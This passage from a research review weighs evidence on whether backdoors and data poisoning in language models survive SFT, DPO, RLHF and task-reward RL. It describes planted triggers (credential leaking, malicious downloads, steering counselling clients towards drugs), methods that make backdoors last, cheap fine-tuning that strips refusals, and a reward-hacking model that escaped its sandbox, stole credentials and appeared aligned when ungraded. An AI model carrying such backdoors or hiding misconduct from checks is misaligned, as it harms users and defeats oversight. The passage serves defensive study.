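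*On the Permanence of Backdoors in Evolving Models* (2022) proves that enough clean fine-tuning will remove a backdoor if the loss is strongly convex, meaning it is shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point. Training on clean data then ends near the same place wherever it began. The loss of a large neural network does not have this shape, so the proof does not apply to it, and many different settings of the weights can fit the clean data equally well. *Backdoor Mitigation by Distance-Driven Detoxification* (2024) found that ordinary fine-tuning often left models trapped in a region where the backdoor loss was still low.

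### How SFT, DPO and task-reward RL compare

The other training methods cover different inputs and push different things down.

| Method | What it covers | What it pushes down |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF | Training prompts, with the model's own answers | Answers that the reward model scores low |
| SFT | Prompts in the dataset, each with a supplied answer | Nothing in particular: other answers lose whatever probability the supplied one gains |
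| DPO | Prompts in the comparisons, each with two supplied answers | The rejected answer |
| Task-reward RL | Training tasks, with the model's own attempts | Attempts that fail the automatic check |

#### SFT

In Cheng and colleagues' simplified model, SFT leaves only the strategies that its examples support on the prompts it covers, while reinforcement learning keeps all the strategies that earn the highest reward, in the same relative proportions as before. A planted behaviour that earned full reward would therefore survive reinforcement learning, but SFT on good answers to the same prompts would remove it.

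SFT also seems to change more of the behaviour outside its training data than reinforcement learning does. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on maths, science questions and tool use. They trained dozens of versions with SFT and reinforcement learning under different settings, and compared each method's best trade-offs between learning the new task and keeping old abilities. For a similar improvement on the new task, reinforcement learning left scores on unrelated tests almost unchanged, while SFT lowered them substantially. They attribute this to the fact that reinforcement learning trains on the model's own answers. It adjusts how often the model does things it already does, so the model stays close to its starting point even without a KL penalty.

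The difference in forgetting is better established than its explanation. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) also found that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting, but the correlation between forgetting and KL divergence was a moderate 0.52. In *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026), reinforcement learning preserved more of the model's internal circuits despite a larger KL divergence. The difference is also not universal. Cheng and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a Qwen and a Gemma model on the same maths problems, and the two models' scores on many other tasks moved in opposite directions.

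These experiments measured ordinary abilities, not backdoors. But the model also learned the backdoor earlier, so a method that preserves old abilities will probably preserve more of the backdoor.

#### DPO

DPO can penalise an answer that the model would not generate, because the rejected answer comes from the dataset. If the comparisons include bad login advice as a rejected answer to ordinary questions, DPO makes that advice less likely there, even though the assistant gives it only after the trigger phrase. Some of the effect may carry over to triggered prompts. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that DPO on clean data deactivated a backdoor, although the reference model was also poisoned.

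A poisoned reference model can still distort DPO's results, because DPO measures success relative to the reference model. Suppose again that the harmful answer starts at 99% and the safe one at 1%, and that training continues until DPO's formula gives a 95% preference for the safe answer. With β = 1, the model would still give the harmful answer 84% of the time. With β = 0.2, the value Hu and colleagues used, reaching 95% requires a much larger change to the model, and the harmful answer almost disappears.

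DPO has less control than RLHF over answers missing from its data. *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) proves that DPO is guaranteed to find the best model only if the data cover every answer the model might give. RLHF needs coverage only of answers that a model close to π₀ would give, because it keeps sampling and checking the model's current answers. According to *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), DPO's solution can be arbitrary for answers outside the data. Making one wording of the bad advice less likely could therefore make another wording more likely.

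The effect of SFT and DPO also varies with position in an answer. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) argues that when these methods teach a model to refuse, nearly all the correction falls on the first few tokens. The model learns to open with a refusal, but training does little to change the harmful text that could follow a different opening.

#### Task-reward RL

Task-reward RL can have the same objective and the same best solution as RLHF. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) identifies the source of the reward as the only difference, but that difference matters a lot for a backdoor. Zhan and colleagues' programming agents received a reward of 1 for fixing a software problem, partial credit for a patch that resembled the correct one, and 0 for no patch. An agent that leaked login credentials and then fixed the problem would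 also receive 1. Because leaking would not change the reward, a 99% leak rate would stay at 99% under the formula, even if every training task contained the trigger. The rate would fall only if leaking made the agent worse at the task, for example by using up its steps.

Developers can write rewards that penalise such harm. *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) describes tool-use training in which an attempt that meets every requirement but has a side effect nobody asked for scores 0 instead of 1. This penalises only the side effects that the checking program can detect, and it can penalise a backdoor's side effects only if the agent encounters the trigger during training.

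### What the theory predicts

The easiest harm to reverse should be a model's loss of refusals. Developers routinely include harmful requests in safety training, so SFT, DPO and RLHF can all train the model to refuse them again. Task-reward RL should do little to restore refusals unless its tasks include refusing such requests. A general change in the model's character also appears on ordinary prompts, so safety training should reduce it on those prompts, but it may persist in contexts that the training prompts don't cover.

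If the training data include a backdoor's trigger, SFT on good answers should largely eliminate the planted response to prompts like those in the data. RLHF should make the response rare if the harm is obvious to raters, but may barely change it if the harm is subtle. DPO should also make it rare, but only if the rejected answers include that kind of bad answer. Task-reward RL should leave the backdoor in place unless the backdoor lowers the agent's reward.

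If the trigger is absent from training, every method can remove the backdoor only by eroding it. SFT should erode it most, especially on clean data that resemble the situations in which the backdoor acts. RLHF and task-reward RL should erode it least, because they tend to stay close to the starting model. DPO is probably nearer to SFT, since Shenfeld and colleagues found that SimPO, a similar method that also learns from supplied pairs of answers, forgot about as much as SFT did. The theory gives only this rough order, not whether a particular run will leave the attack success rate at 50% or 0.5%.

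## What experiments show about removal by safety training

Further training has reduced some backdoors from over 90% attack success to almost zero, partly weakened others and left some unchanged. It usually works best when the new examples correct the kind of behaviour the attacker planted. These examples don't need to contain the trigger. Most of this evidence comes from SFT, DPO or task-reward RL. Two studies from 2026 tested RLHF in the strict sense, with a reward model, and their results differ sharply.

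### Removal that worked

Souly and colleagues started with two versions of GPT-3.5-turbo that answered in German whenever a question contained the trigger. One had learned this from 90 poisoned examples out of 10,000, and the other from 180. The researchers fine-tuned both on questions written in German and answered in English. Between 50 and 100 of these examples cut the attack success rate sharply, and 100 brought it below 30%, though not to zero.

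None of the corrective examples contained the trigger. They taught the model to answer in English even when it had a good reason to use German, much as safety training teaches a model to refuse harmful requests. Weakening the backdoor took about as many examples as planting it had.

The same approach worked better on Pythia, the 6.9-billion-parameter model that had learned the German backdoor during pretraining. After 2,000 corrective examples, attack success was almost 0%. First training some copies on 52,000 general instructions made little difference.

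These tests favoured the defender, because the researchers knew what they had planted. To target its own problem in the same way, the accounting company would need conversations in which customers complain about two-step login and the assistant tells them to keep it on. It would have no reason to write those unless it already suspected bad login advice. It could instead write corrective examples for the behaviours it most fears, such as false tax advice or payments to the wrong account. At 100 examples each, 50 guesses would require 5,000 conversations, half the size of its dataset. Bad advice is also subtler than a change of language, so 100 examples might not be enough.

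Enough clean training can disable a planted behaviour without targeting it. Souly and colleagues first trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on all the poisoned examples, which taught it to answer harmful requests containing a trigger, and then on ordinary, harmless instructions. After 100,000 harmless instructions, attack success was close to zero, however many poisoned examples the model had seen. The same kind of clean data made hardly any difference when the researchers mixed it with the poisoned examples, probably because fresh poisoned examples kept renewing the backdoor. To get this benefit, a company would need a separate round of clean training after training on the suspect data.

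Clean pretraining worked more slowly. In one experiment, researchers trained Pythia on five poisoned batches near the end of pretraining, then on clean text for the remaining 1,000 or so steps. Attack success fell roughly logarithmically, so each further drop of the same size takes several times as much training as the last. The backdoor also became more precise. Phrases resembling the trigger sometimes activated it at first but soon stopped doing so, which made the backdoor harder to find by testing approximate triggers.

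### Poison in the pretraining text

In early 2024, Hubinger and colleagues found that some planted backdoors survive SFT, RLHF and adversarial training (training on inputs chosen to provoke bad behaviour), according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). Later that year, Zhang, Rando and colleagues tested whether poison in the pretraining text could also last, in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*.

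They pretrained models of 604 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were poisoned. They then applied SFT and DPO, using examples of both helpful and safe behaviour. Each poisoned model had learned one of four behaviours:

- Denial of service: it writes gibberish after the trigger.
- Context extraction: it repeats its prompt, which may contain private information, after the trigger.
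- Jailbreaking: it answers harmful requests after the trigger.
- Belief manipulation: it favours a particular product or states a false fact, with no trigger needed.

All of these attacks except jailbreaking measurably survived safety training. The trigger still produced gibberish in up to 100% of answers. This backdoor survived even when only 0.001% of the text was poisoned. Under a hand-written attack, poisoned models with more than a billion parameters leaked more of their prompts than clean models did. Models also still expressed the preferences and false beliefs they had learned from the poisoned text.

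The jailbreak was different probably because safety training dealt with it directly. Zhang and colleagues took the harmful requests in their poisoned documents from HH-RLHF, a public dataset, and used preferred answers from the same dataset for safety training. The models learned to refuse the same kind of request that the poison had taught them to answer. The safety data was much less relevant to the models' preference for one printer brand over another.

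But the trigger still had some effect. When it was present, the jailbreak models often produced broken text, which clean models did not. The classifier checked the answers for unsafe content, so it did not count broken text as a successful attack. Zhang and colleagues suggest that their models, trained on about 5% of the full dataset for that model family, may have been too weak to write a coherent harmful answer. A more capable model might have written one. Safety training may therefore have suppressed this backdoor rather than removed it.

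### RLHF with a reward model

*Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* reports the most encouraging result for RLHF. The researchers fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and three Qwen3 models (1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters) on 20,000 ordinary instructions and 4,500 harmful requests paired with refusals. In 2% of the harmful requests (90 examples), they added a trigger and replaced the refusal with a harmful answer. The attack then succeeded over 90% of the time when the trigger was present, while the models still refused almost all harmful requests without it.

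Next, the researchers trained a reward model on clean human comparisons about harmlessness and used it for PPO. Attack success fell to near zero in all four models. DPO on the same comparisons also brought it close to zero. Each test used 250 harmful requests, so even zero successful attacks would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.2%.

The theory would predict a worse outcome than this, because the clean comparisons did not include the trigger. The likely reason for the better result is that a triggered request was an ordinary harmful request with a short phrase added, so anything that made the models refuse harmful requests more firmly would easily carry over to it.

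The researchers describe the backdoor as deactivated rather than eliminated, because the attack succeeded when they poisoned the preference data too. That evidence is weaker than it sounds, since those models had no clean safety training between poisoned SFT and poisoned preference training. When the researchers did insert a round of clean DPO, poisoning the later reward model did not restore the backdoor. Clean DPO may therefore have done more than deactivate it, although one failed attempt to restore it doesn't prove that it was gone.

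Xia, Shang and Zhang (2026) found RLHF much less effective in *Interactive Backdoor Attacks in LLM-Based Proactive Dialogue Systems*. They fine-tuned Llama 3, again with 8 billion parameters, on Chinese counselling conversations, including 500 poisoned ones. When a client used the trigger phrase, the model began steering them towards treatment that a third party wanted to promote. One version recommended a particular drug in its next reply, another worked up to the drug over three replies, and a third kept promoting treatment through 15 replies to a simulated client.

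They then ran RLHF using 10,000 English comparisons between safer and less safe answers. Attack success fell from 84% to 51% for the immediate recommendation, from 66% to 49% for the three-step version, and from 87% to 77% for the open-ended one. DPO on the same comparisons left the rates at 85%, 66% and 83%.

The open-ended figures overstate the backdoor's effect. When Xia and colleagues gave a clean model the same conversations, it also guided the client towards treatment in 60% of its replies, because a conversation that has turned to treatment tends to stay on that topic. The poisoned model's rate was 87%, so the poison accounted for only about 27 percentage points. The three-step version is easier to interpret because a clean model never completed it.

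The contrast between the two studies is clearer in odds. For the immediate recommendation, RLHF lowered the odds of the planted reply from 5.4:1 to about 1:1, a factor of five. In the harmful-request experiment, the odds started at 9:1 or higher and fell by a factor of about 900, if "near zero" means 1%.

A mismatch between the safety data and the backdoor probably explains much of this gap. The comparisons were in English and about general safety, while the planted behaviour was a polite suggestion, in Chinese, that a distressed person consider medication. A reward model trained on such comparisons is unlikely to give that suggestion a low score. Xia and colleagues describe both methods as generic baselines, not adapted to the language or the subject. The language, the subject and how obvious the harm was all differed, so the experiment can't show which mattered most.

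Neither study supports the theoretical guess that DPO would erode an untriggered backdoor more than RLHF does. DPO did about as well as RLHF on harmful requests and worse in counselling.

### Programming agents

Zhan and colleagues tested training that a company might give an agent built on someone else's model. Their backdoored programming agents uploaded a file of login credentials when they encountered a certain comment in the code. The attack initially succeeded 100% of the time. The researchers applied 3,000 steps of SFT on clean recordings of solved programming problems, then 150 steps of task-reward RL on other problems.

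SFT cut attack success to 8% in the 3-billion-parameter model, 20% in the 7-billion and 7% in the 30-billion. After RL the rates were 7%, 20% and 8%. Each rate comes from 100 triggered prompts, so the changes during RL are negligible, at most one prompt per model. The fall during SFT is far too large to be chance. The 95% confidence interval is about 13% to 29% for a 20% result and about 3% to 14% for a 7% result. Longer SFT on the same data reduced attack success further in the 7-billion-parameter model but did not eliminate it.

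The researchers also ran a test in which the trigger appeared at the earliest possible point in a session. Here the 30-billion-parameter model went from 6% before RL to 12% after it, while the smaller models stayed at 0% and 2%. It looks as though RL doubled the backdoor's strength, but the evidence is only six prompts. Suppose that the true rate was 9% both times. The difference between two independent tests of 100 prompts would then have a standard deviation of

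√(2 × 0.09 × 0.91 / 100) ≈ 0.04

or four percentage points, and chance alone would produce a gap of six points or more about one time in six. The two tests used the same prompts, so the true probability could be lower. On the other hand, this was the largest of six changes that the researchers measured in their ordinary backdoored models, and the more changes one measures, the likelier it is that one of them will be large by accident. Zhan and colleagues leave open whether the rise would happen again.

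Two results, both consistent with the theory, provide better evidence that task-reward RL fails to remove backdoors. In *Malice in Agentland*, it left attack success essentially unchanged. *Kerkoporta* (2026) reports that planting a backdoor in coding agents reduced their performance, and that a short phase of RL restored most or all of the lost performance while the attack kept working.

The survival rate of the backdoor in the 30-billion-parameter model might be different in a backdoored model that still performed well. Planting the backdoor reduced the number of test problems the model solved from 101 out of 300 to 20, and the later training did not restore its performance. A company that knew how well the original model worked would probably have noticed the drop.

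### The results side by side

The attack success rates below come from different tests, so they are more useful for seeing the general pattern than for comparing small differences between studies. Where a row lists several models or versions, their rates appear in the same order.

| Study | Planted behaviour | Planted during | Model size | Training applied | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
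| Souly and colleagues | Answering in German | SFT | Undisclosed | SFT, 100 corrective examples | Over 80% | Below 30% |
| Souly and colleagues | Answering in German | Pretraining | 6.9B | SFT, 2,000 corrective examples | High | Almost 0% |
| Souly and colleagues | Harmful answers | Start of SFT | 8B | SFT, 100,000 ordinary examples | Varied | Near 0% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Gibberish | Pretraining | 604M to 7B | SFT, then DPO | Not measured | Up to 100% |
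| Zhang and colleagues | Harmful answers | Pretraining | 604M to 7B | SFT, then DPO | Not measured | Similar to clean models |
| *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* | Harmful answers | SFT | 1.7B to 8B | RLHF | Over 90% | Near 0% |
| *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* | Harmful answers | SFT | 1.7B | DPO | Over 90% | 0% |
| Xia and colleagues | Promoting treatment (immediate, three-step, open-ended) | SFT | 8B | RLHF | 84%, 66%, 87% | 51%, 49%, 77% |
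| Xia and colleagues | Promoting treatment (immediate, three-step, open-ended) | SFT | 8B | DPO | 84%, 66%, 87% | 85%, 66%, 83% |
| Zhan and colleagues | Leaking credentials | SFT | 3B, 7B, 30B | Clean SFT | 100%, 100%, 100% | 8%, 20%, 7% |
| Zhan and colleagues | Leaking credentials | SFT | 3B, 7B, 30B | Task-reward RL after that SFT | 8%, 20%, 7% | 7%, 20%, 8% |

### Why the results disagree

Researchers have suggested several explanations for why some backdoors survive safety training. How well the training covers the planted behaviour fits the most results, and the strength of the backdoor has the most direct experimental support. Evidence is mixed on the effects of model size, the stage at which the poison entered and the use of adapters.

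#### Coverage of the planted behaviour

Safety training came closest to completely removing a planted behaviour when its examples dealt with that same behaviour. This happened with the German questions answered in English and in both experiments where safety training covered harmful requests. The programming agents were an intermediate case. Their clean sessions showed normal conduct in similar situations but included no corrections of leaks, and 7% to 20% of attacks still succeeded. Much more of the planted behaviour survived when the safety data had little to do with it, as with gibberish or Chinese counselling.

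In all these cases the training covered the behaviour but did not include the trigger. This helps defenders, because they can more easily guess which kinds of harm an attacker might want than guess the trigger phrase. The previous section's distinction between prompts with and without the trigger is also too sharp, because a model can apply what it learned from ordinary prompts to triggered ones if the two are similar enough.

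The main exception is the Llama model that lost its backdoor after training on 100,000 instructions, none of which involved a harmful request. A large amount of clean training may make up for poor coverage. The studies also differ in many ways besides coverage, so this explanation rests on comparing separate experiments rather than on a controlled test. A better test would be to plant one backdoor and then train copies of the model on different safety data.

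#### Model size

If larger models retained backdoors more strongly, safety training would become less effective against them as models grew. The clearest sign of this is in Hu and colleagues' results, where final attack success rose from 13% at 0.6 billion parameters to 93% at 4 billion. However, the larger models may have learned the backdoor better in the first place.

Other studies show no steady trend with model size. Among the programming agents, the middle-sized model kept the most backdoored behaviour. RLHF brought attack success close to zero in models ranging from 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. Zhang and colleagues found a clear effect of size only for context extraction. None of these comparisons includes models above 30 billion parameters, so they provide little evidence about much larger ones.

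#### The stage at which the poison entered

The evidence is mixed on whether poison is harder to remove when it comes from the pretraining text, which everything the model learns afterwards builds on. The gibberish backdoor in Zhang and colleagues' models suggests that it is, as does the 4-billion-parameter agent of Hu and colleagues, which stayed at about 92% after SFT, DPO and RL. But Pythia's German backdoor also came from pretraining, and 2,000 examples almost eliminated it, while the counselling backdoor largely survived even though it came from SFT.

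The amount of poison also differed. Poisoning 0.1% of 100 billion tokens put 100 million poisoned tokens throughout pretraining, whereas Pythia was trained on far fewer, in a short stretch of additional training. The pretraining backdoors that lasted may have persisted because the model was trained on them more often, or because the later training did not cover them, rather than because they were introduced earlier.

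#### Adapters and full-weight training

Many companies fine-tune models with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which is cheaper than changing every weight. LoRA leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small addition to them, called an adapter. For a square table of weights W with d rows and d columns, the result is

W′ = W + s · B · A

Here B has d rows and r columns, A has r rows and d columns, and s is a scaling factor. If d is 4,096 and r is 16, the company trains 131,072 numbers instead of about 16.8 million.

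Clean training with LoRA often leaves a backdoor in place that full-weight training would partly overwrite. Earlier researchers mostly blamed the small number of trained weights. Luong and Chen (2026), in *Why LoRA Fails to Forget*, argue that the real problem is that the adapter has too little influence and partly reinforces the wrong features. For a simple linear classifier, they prove that the correct answer beats the attacker's answer on a triggered input when

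s > (ρ_bd / ρ_eff) · (σ_pre / σ_Δ)

σ_pre is the most that the original weights can amplify an input, and σ_Δ is the same quantity for B · A. ρ_bd measures how strongly the trigger pushes towards the attacker's answer. ρ_eff, which must be positive, measures how strongly the adapter favours the correct answer, minus the most that adding the trigger can change this. If ρ_bd is 0.6, ρ_eff is 0.3 and the original weights amplify inputs 20 times as much as the adapter, s has to be greater than 40.

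In the models examined, the original weights were much stronger than the adapter in every layer, and ordinary LoRA training rarely reached the threshold, partly because the poisoned models were already good at the new task. One model classified 86% of test examples correctly before any fine-tuning, so its adapter had little left to learn.

Luong and Chen studied text classification, mostly with models much smaller than a modern assistant, so the threshold may not carry over to chat models. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, PPO brought attack success close to zero even with LoRA adapters. Good coverage may matter more than the number of weights that training can change.

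An adapter could even make a backdoor easier to remove if the attacker's training also used one. Souly and colleagues suspect that OpenAI's service fine-tuned GPT-3.5-turbo with something like LoRA. If so, the backdoor would have been stored in relatively few weights, which may be why so few corrective examples weakened it.

#### Strength of the backdoor

Two backdoors can both succeed on every test prompt and still differ greatly in strength, because the probability that the model produces the planted command can keep rising after the success rate reaches 100%. Zhan and colleagues compared versions of one backdoored model that differed in strength but initially responded similarly to clean training. After the same supervised fine-tuning, attack success was 23% in the weakest versions and as high as 95% in the strongest.

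This may also explain why the 7-billion-parameter programming agent kept more of its backdoor than the others. It gave the planted command a probability of about 99.998%, compared with 99.995% in the larger model and 99.993% in the smaller one. The probability of doing anything else was therefore more than three times as high in the smallest model as in the 7-billion-parameter model. However, according to the first-order formula, clean training also worked against the backdoor least in the 7-billion-parameter model, so three models are not enough to separate the two causes.

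How long a backdoor lasts may depend on more than its initial strength. Souly and colleagues gave Pythia the same backdoor using three different mixtures of poisoned and clean data. All three versions reached nearly 100% attack success, but clean pretraining then weakened them at different speeds. One version's attack success fell faster than another's at first but was higher after 3,000 steps. A company therefore can't use a backdoor's initial success rate, or its decline early in clean training, to tell how much will remain at the end.

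An attacker who supplies the base model can also prepare it so that more of the backdoor survives. In Zhan and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter model, this raised attack success from 20% to 76%, measured after both stages of training.

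## How harmful behaviour returns after safety training

A model can behave well in every test after safety training and still misbehave later because a trigger appears, it starts doing a different kind of work, or somebody trains it further. Sometimes the safety training had only suppressed the behaviour temporarily, and sometimes it had never affected the behaviour and the tests had missed it.

### When a trigger appears

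Hu and colleagues followed a backdoor through the whole training of an agent. They pretrained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1% of it poisoned. The poison linked a trigger to a command that downloads and runs a script from an attacker's server. They then used only clean data to train each model to work at the command line. SFT used about 144,000 examples, including 15,000 of safe behaviour. DPO used about 9,400 pairs of safer and less safe answers, and task-reward RL used 200 command-line tasks.

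The main trigger was a kind of file path found on the target organisation's machines. The researchers also tried a rare trigger, which an attacker would have to plant where the agent would read it. They gave each model about 1,000 triggered prompts, collected 32 answers to each, and counted the attack as successful on a prompt if at least one answer contained the planted command. The table shows the average success rate over three training runs, measured after each stage.

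| Trigger | Model size | Pretraining | SFT | DPO | Task-reward RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| File path | 0.6B | 8.0% | 14.2% | 15.4% | 13.1% |
| File path | 1.7B | 2.9% | 55.9% | 56.0% | 51.9% |
| File path | 4B | 30.2% | 92.0% | 91.3% | 92.7% |
| Rare | 4B | 0.4% | 13.1% | 13.8% | 10.5% |

The planted command was usually rare after pretraining. Two of the three 4-billion-parameter runs with the file-path trigger had rates below 5%, but the third reached 85%, which raised the average to 30%. Hu and colleagues attribute the low rates to the chat format of the test prompts, which a pretrained model has not yet learned. Once SFT had taught the format, the models could act on the link between trigger and command that they had learned in pretraining. A company that tests a pretrained model and finds nothing could therefore bring out a backdoor with its own clean fine-tuning.

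DPO and task-reward RL then left the largest model's rate almost unchanged. The false-trigger rate on standard clean prompts was 0.0% after SFT, DPO and RL, and the poisoned models did about as well as unpoisoned ones on ordinary command-line tasks. The DPO pairs covered harmful requests, while the triggered prompts were routine requests to set up a machine, so the safety data was barely relevant to the planted behaviour.

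The table shows results for the more durable of two kinds of poison. With the other kind, the file-path trigger's final success rate in the largest model was only 3.2%.

This attack also needed far more poisoned documents than the simple backdoors of Souly and colleagues, who made models write gibberish with 250. The 0.1% rate corresponds to about 500,000 documents. Hu and colleagues also tried 250 documents in five training runs across the three model sizes, and none of the finished agents produced the command. With 2,500 documents, the rare trigger still worked on 1.4% of prompts in the largest model, but this was a single run, and a run with 50,000 documents gave only 0.8%.

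Success rose with model size for both triggers. All three sizes trained on the same amount of text, so the larger models did not see more poison. Hu and colleagues suggest that larger models are better at retaining a rare association through later training. The low success rates after pretraining can't show whether larger models had also learned the association better, because no model had yet learned the format of the test.

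The trend is less regular in individual runs than in the averages. Final rates for the file-path trigger ranged from 0.5% to 31% across runs of the smallest model and from 24% to 84% across runs of the middle-sized one. In a separate comparison with one run per model and 50,000 poisoned documents in each, the rare trigger worked 21% of the time in a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on 40 billion tokens, but only 0.8% of the time in the 4-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion. The larger model's extra clean text may have diluted the poison, or the difference may be due to chance.

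#### One attempt and many

Counting a success when any of 32 attempts works gives much higher rates than counting single attempts. If each attempt independently has probability p of success, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For p = 2% and n = 32, this is 1 − 0.98³², or about 48%. Hu and colleagues report both kinds of rate, so it is possible to compare the formula with what happened. These are the rates after the last stage of training:

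| Trigger | Model size | One attempt | 32 attempts, by the formula | 32 attempts, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| File path | 0.6B | 0.7% | 20% | 13.1% |
| File path | 1.7B | 10.9% | 98% | 51.9% |
| File path | 4B | 50.9% | Nearly 100% | 92.7% |
| Rare | 0.6B | 0.1% | 3% | 2.1% |
| Rare | 1.7B | 0.4% | 12% | 4.0% |
| Rare | 4B | 1.8% | 44% | 10.5% |

The measured rates are lower because the formula assumes the same chance of success on every prompt and in every training run, but some prompts and runs were far more likely than others to produce the command. With the rare trigger in the largest model, about nine in ten prompts never produced the command, and roughly one in six attempts on the remaining prompts did.

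The 93% figure is relevant when an attacker can keep trying, since one success is enough, or when a deployed agent may meet the trigger many times. Most other studies count one answer per prompt, so 51% is the figure to compare with theirs.

Because backdoored answers cluster on certain prompts, someone testing a suspected trigger is more likely to expose the backdoor by trying many prompts than by repeating one. At the average rate for the rare trigger, one answer to each of 32 different prompts would have about a 44% chance of exposing the backdoor, compared with 10.5% for 32 answers to the same prompt.

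### When the setting changes

A model can behave well in one setting and badly in another without anyone having planted a trigger. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found an example in November 2025, in models that had learned reward hacking during reinforcement learning and had become more generally misaligned as a result. The researchers then applied RLHF using prompts that resembled ordinary chat. Dubiński and colleagues report that misalignment fell to zero in chat-like tests, but that up to 70% of it remained in agentic tests.

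The 70% figure is the share of the earlier misconduct that remained in the worst of several tests. For example, a model that had misbehaved in 20% of its attempts at an agent task would still do so in 14%. This is still unusually direct evidence about RLHF, because the same training succeeded in one setting and largely failed in another. It is consistent with the theory that RLHF changes behaviour most on prompts like those it trains on.

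Fine-tuning on narrow data can also make a model's behaviour depend on the prompt. Betley and colleagues, who described emergent misalignment in 2025, fine-tuned GPT-4o on code with security holes. Dubiński and colleagues report that the share of misaligned answers rose from 20% to 65% when the test prompts were changed to resemble coding work.

Another 2025 study by Betley and colleagues used a deliberate trigger. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 3,000 ordinary examples and 90 answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography. The 90 answers shared a distinctive format. The model normally called itself ChatGPT and behaved well, but when asked to use that format, it adopted Hitler's persona and became broadly misaligned.

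Dubiński and colleagues then tried to prevent this with inoculation prompting, which adds an instruction to the prompts during training. When tested without it, seven of ten models called themselves Hitler in at most 1% of answers to the trigger format, compared with an average of 31% for models trained without inoculation. With the instruction, the rate was close to 100%. Some instructions with the opposite meaning also brought the persona back, which even someone who knew exactly what the training data contained might not have predicted.

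#### How much good training leaves behind

Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code, which made it misaligned, and then on 10,000 helpful and harmless conversations. Little misaligned behaviour remained afterwards. When a system prompt asked for answers formatted as code, misaligned answers were about ten times as common as in the standard test, but the rate was still only 0.41%, or about ten of 2,400 answers (eight questions, each answered 100 times per training run, over three runs). The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers.

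This is evidence that the repair was incomplete, but most of the misalignment had gone even when the prompt resembled the bad data. Good data seems to work better in a separate round of training after the bad data than mixed into the same dataset. When 80% of the examples were good conversations and 20% were insecure code, the model gave misaligned answers to 22.3% of the code-like prompts. This rose only to 25.0% when 90% of the data was insecure code. Models trained on either mixture gave almost no misaligned answers in the standard test.

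#### Large models with a grader in view

Dubiński and colleagues call their experiments small-scale and artificial, but similar behaviour appears in a much larger model. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Richard Qi, Benjamin Wright and colleagues (2026) trained an Opus-class Anthropic model on 80 production environments that they knew it could cheat in. In simulated security exercises, the model broke out of its restricted environment, stole credentials and attacked other organisations' systems to get an answer key. Before this training, it never made unauthorised attacks. The trained model appeared aligned in tests with no clear grader and no reward for misbehaving.

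That experiment concerns how misconduct depends on the setting, not whether safety training can repair it. It also shows that the usual checks of a model's behaviour can give little sign of a problem. In its assessment of cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic reported that its audits before release had similarly failed to reveal misalignment as severe as it later found. The company has since added tests aimed at this behaviour, including a hacking exercise with no permitted solution.

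### When somebody trains the model again

Further training can undo safety training even if the new data has nothing to do with safety. Qi and colleagues showed this in 2023 with GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they fine-tuned through OpenAI's public service, and a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model. They gave each model 330 harmful requests before and after fine-tuning, and GPT-4 rated the answers. The table shows the share of answers that received the worst rating.

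| Fine-tuning data | GPT-3.5 Turbo, before | After | Llama 2, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful examples | 1.8% | 88.8% | 0.3% | 50.0% |
| 100 harmful examples | 1.8% | 91.8% | 0.3% | 80.0% |
| Alpaca, ordinary instructions | 5.5% | 31.8% | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Dolly, ordinary instructions | 4.5% | 23.9% | 0.6% | 12.1% |

Training GPT-3.5 Turbo on the ten harmful examples cost less than $0.20, and training Llama 2 on them took only five weight updates. Both models had been through extensive safety training, including RLHF, so the result suggested that this training had changed them only superficially. Ordinary data did less damage, but it matters more to an honest company, which would never train on harmful examples yet might well use a dataset like Alpaca.

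#### More recent models

Guo and colleagues repeated the ordinary-data test in 2026 on two more recent open-weight models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. They compared LoRA with fine-tuning every weight. They also trained copies of both models on 10,000 extra safety examples beforehand, to see whether stronger safety training would last longer. The figures below are the shares of harmful requests that the models answered after training on Alpaca.

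| Model | Before | 100 examples, all weights | 100 examples, LoRA | 5,000 examples, all weights | 5,000 examples, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 6.2% | 75.4% | 2.4% | 71.2% | 44.8% |
| Llama, extra safety training | 0% | 59.6% | 11.0% | 67.6% | 31.2% |
| Qwen | 7.3% | 63.6% | 4.5% | 57.9% | 9.1% |
| Qwen, extra safety training | 0% | 67.5% | 2.5% | 57.6% | 16.7% |

The extra safety examples brought both models to a perfect score before fine-tuning, but gave little protection afterwards. The fine-tuning method mattered much more. Fine-tuning with LoRA on 100 examples left most refusals intact, and on 5,000 examples it preserved more refusals than full fine-tuning did. LoRA changes less of the original model and so preserves more of its behaviour, which is also why it is weak at removing backdoors.

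These results probably overstate the danger of careful fine-tuning. Guo and colleagues made five passes through the data at two and a half times the learning rate that Qi and colleagues used for ordinary data on Llama 2. Qi and colleagues had already found that higher learning rates and smaller batches generally reduced refusals more. The training also damaged Llama's other abilities. Its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell from 69% to 55% after 100 examples and to 28% after 5,000, when guessing would score about 25%. Qwen is the more convincing case because 100 examples undid most of its refusals but lowered its MMLU score by only about five points.

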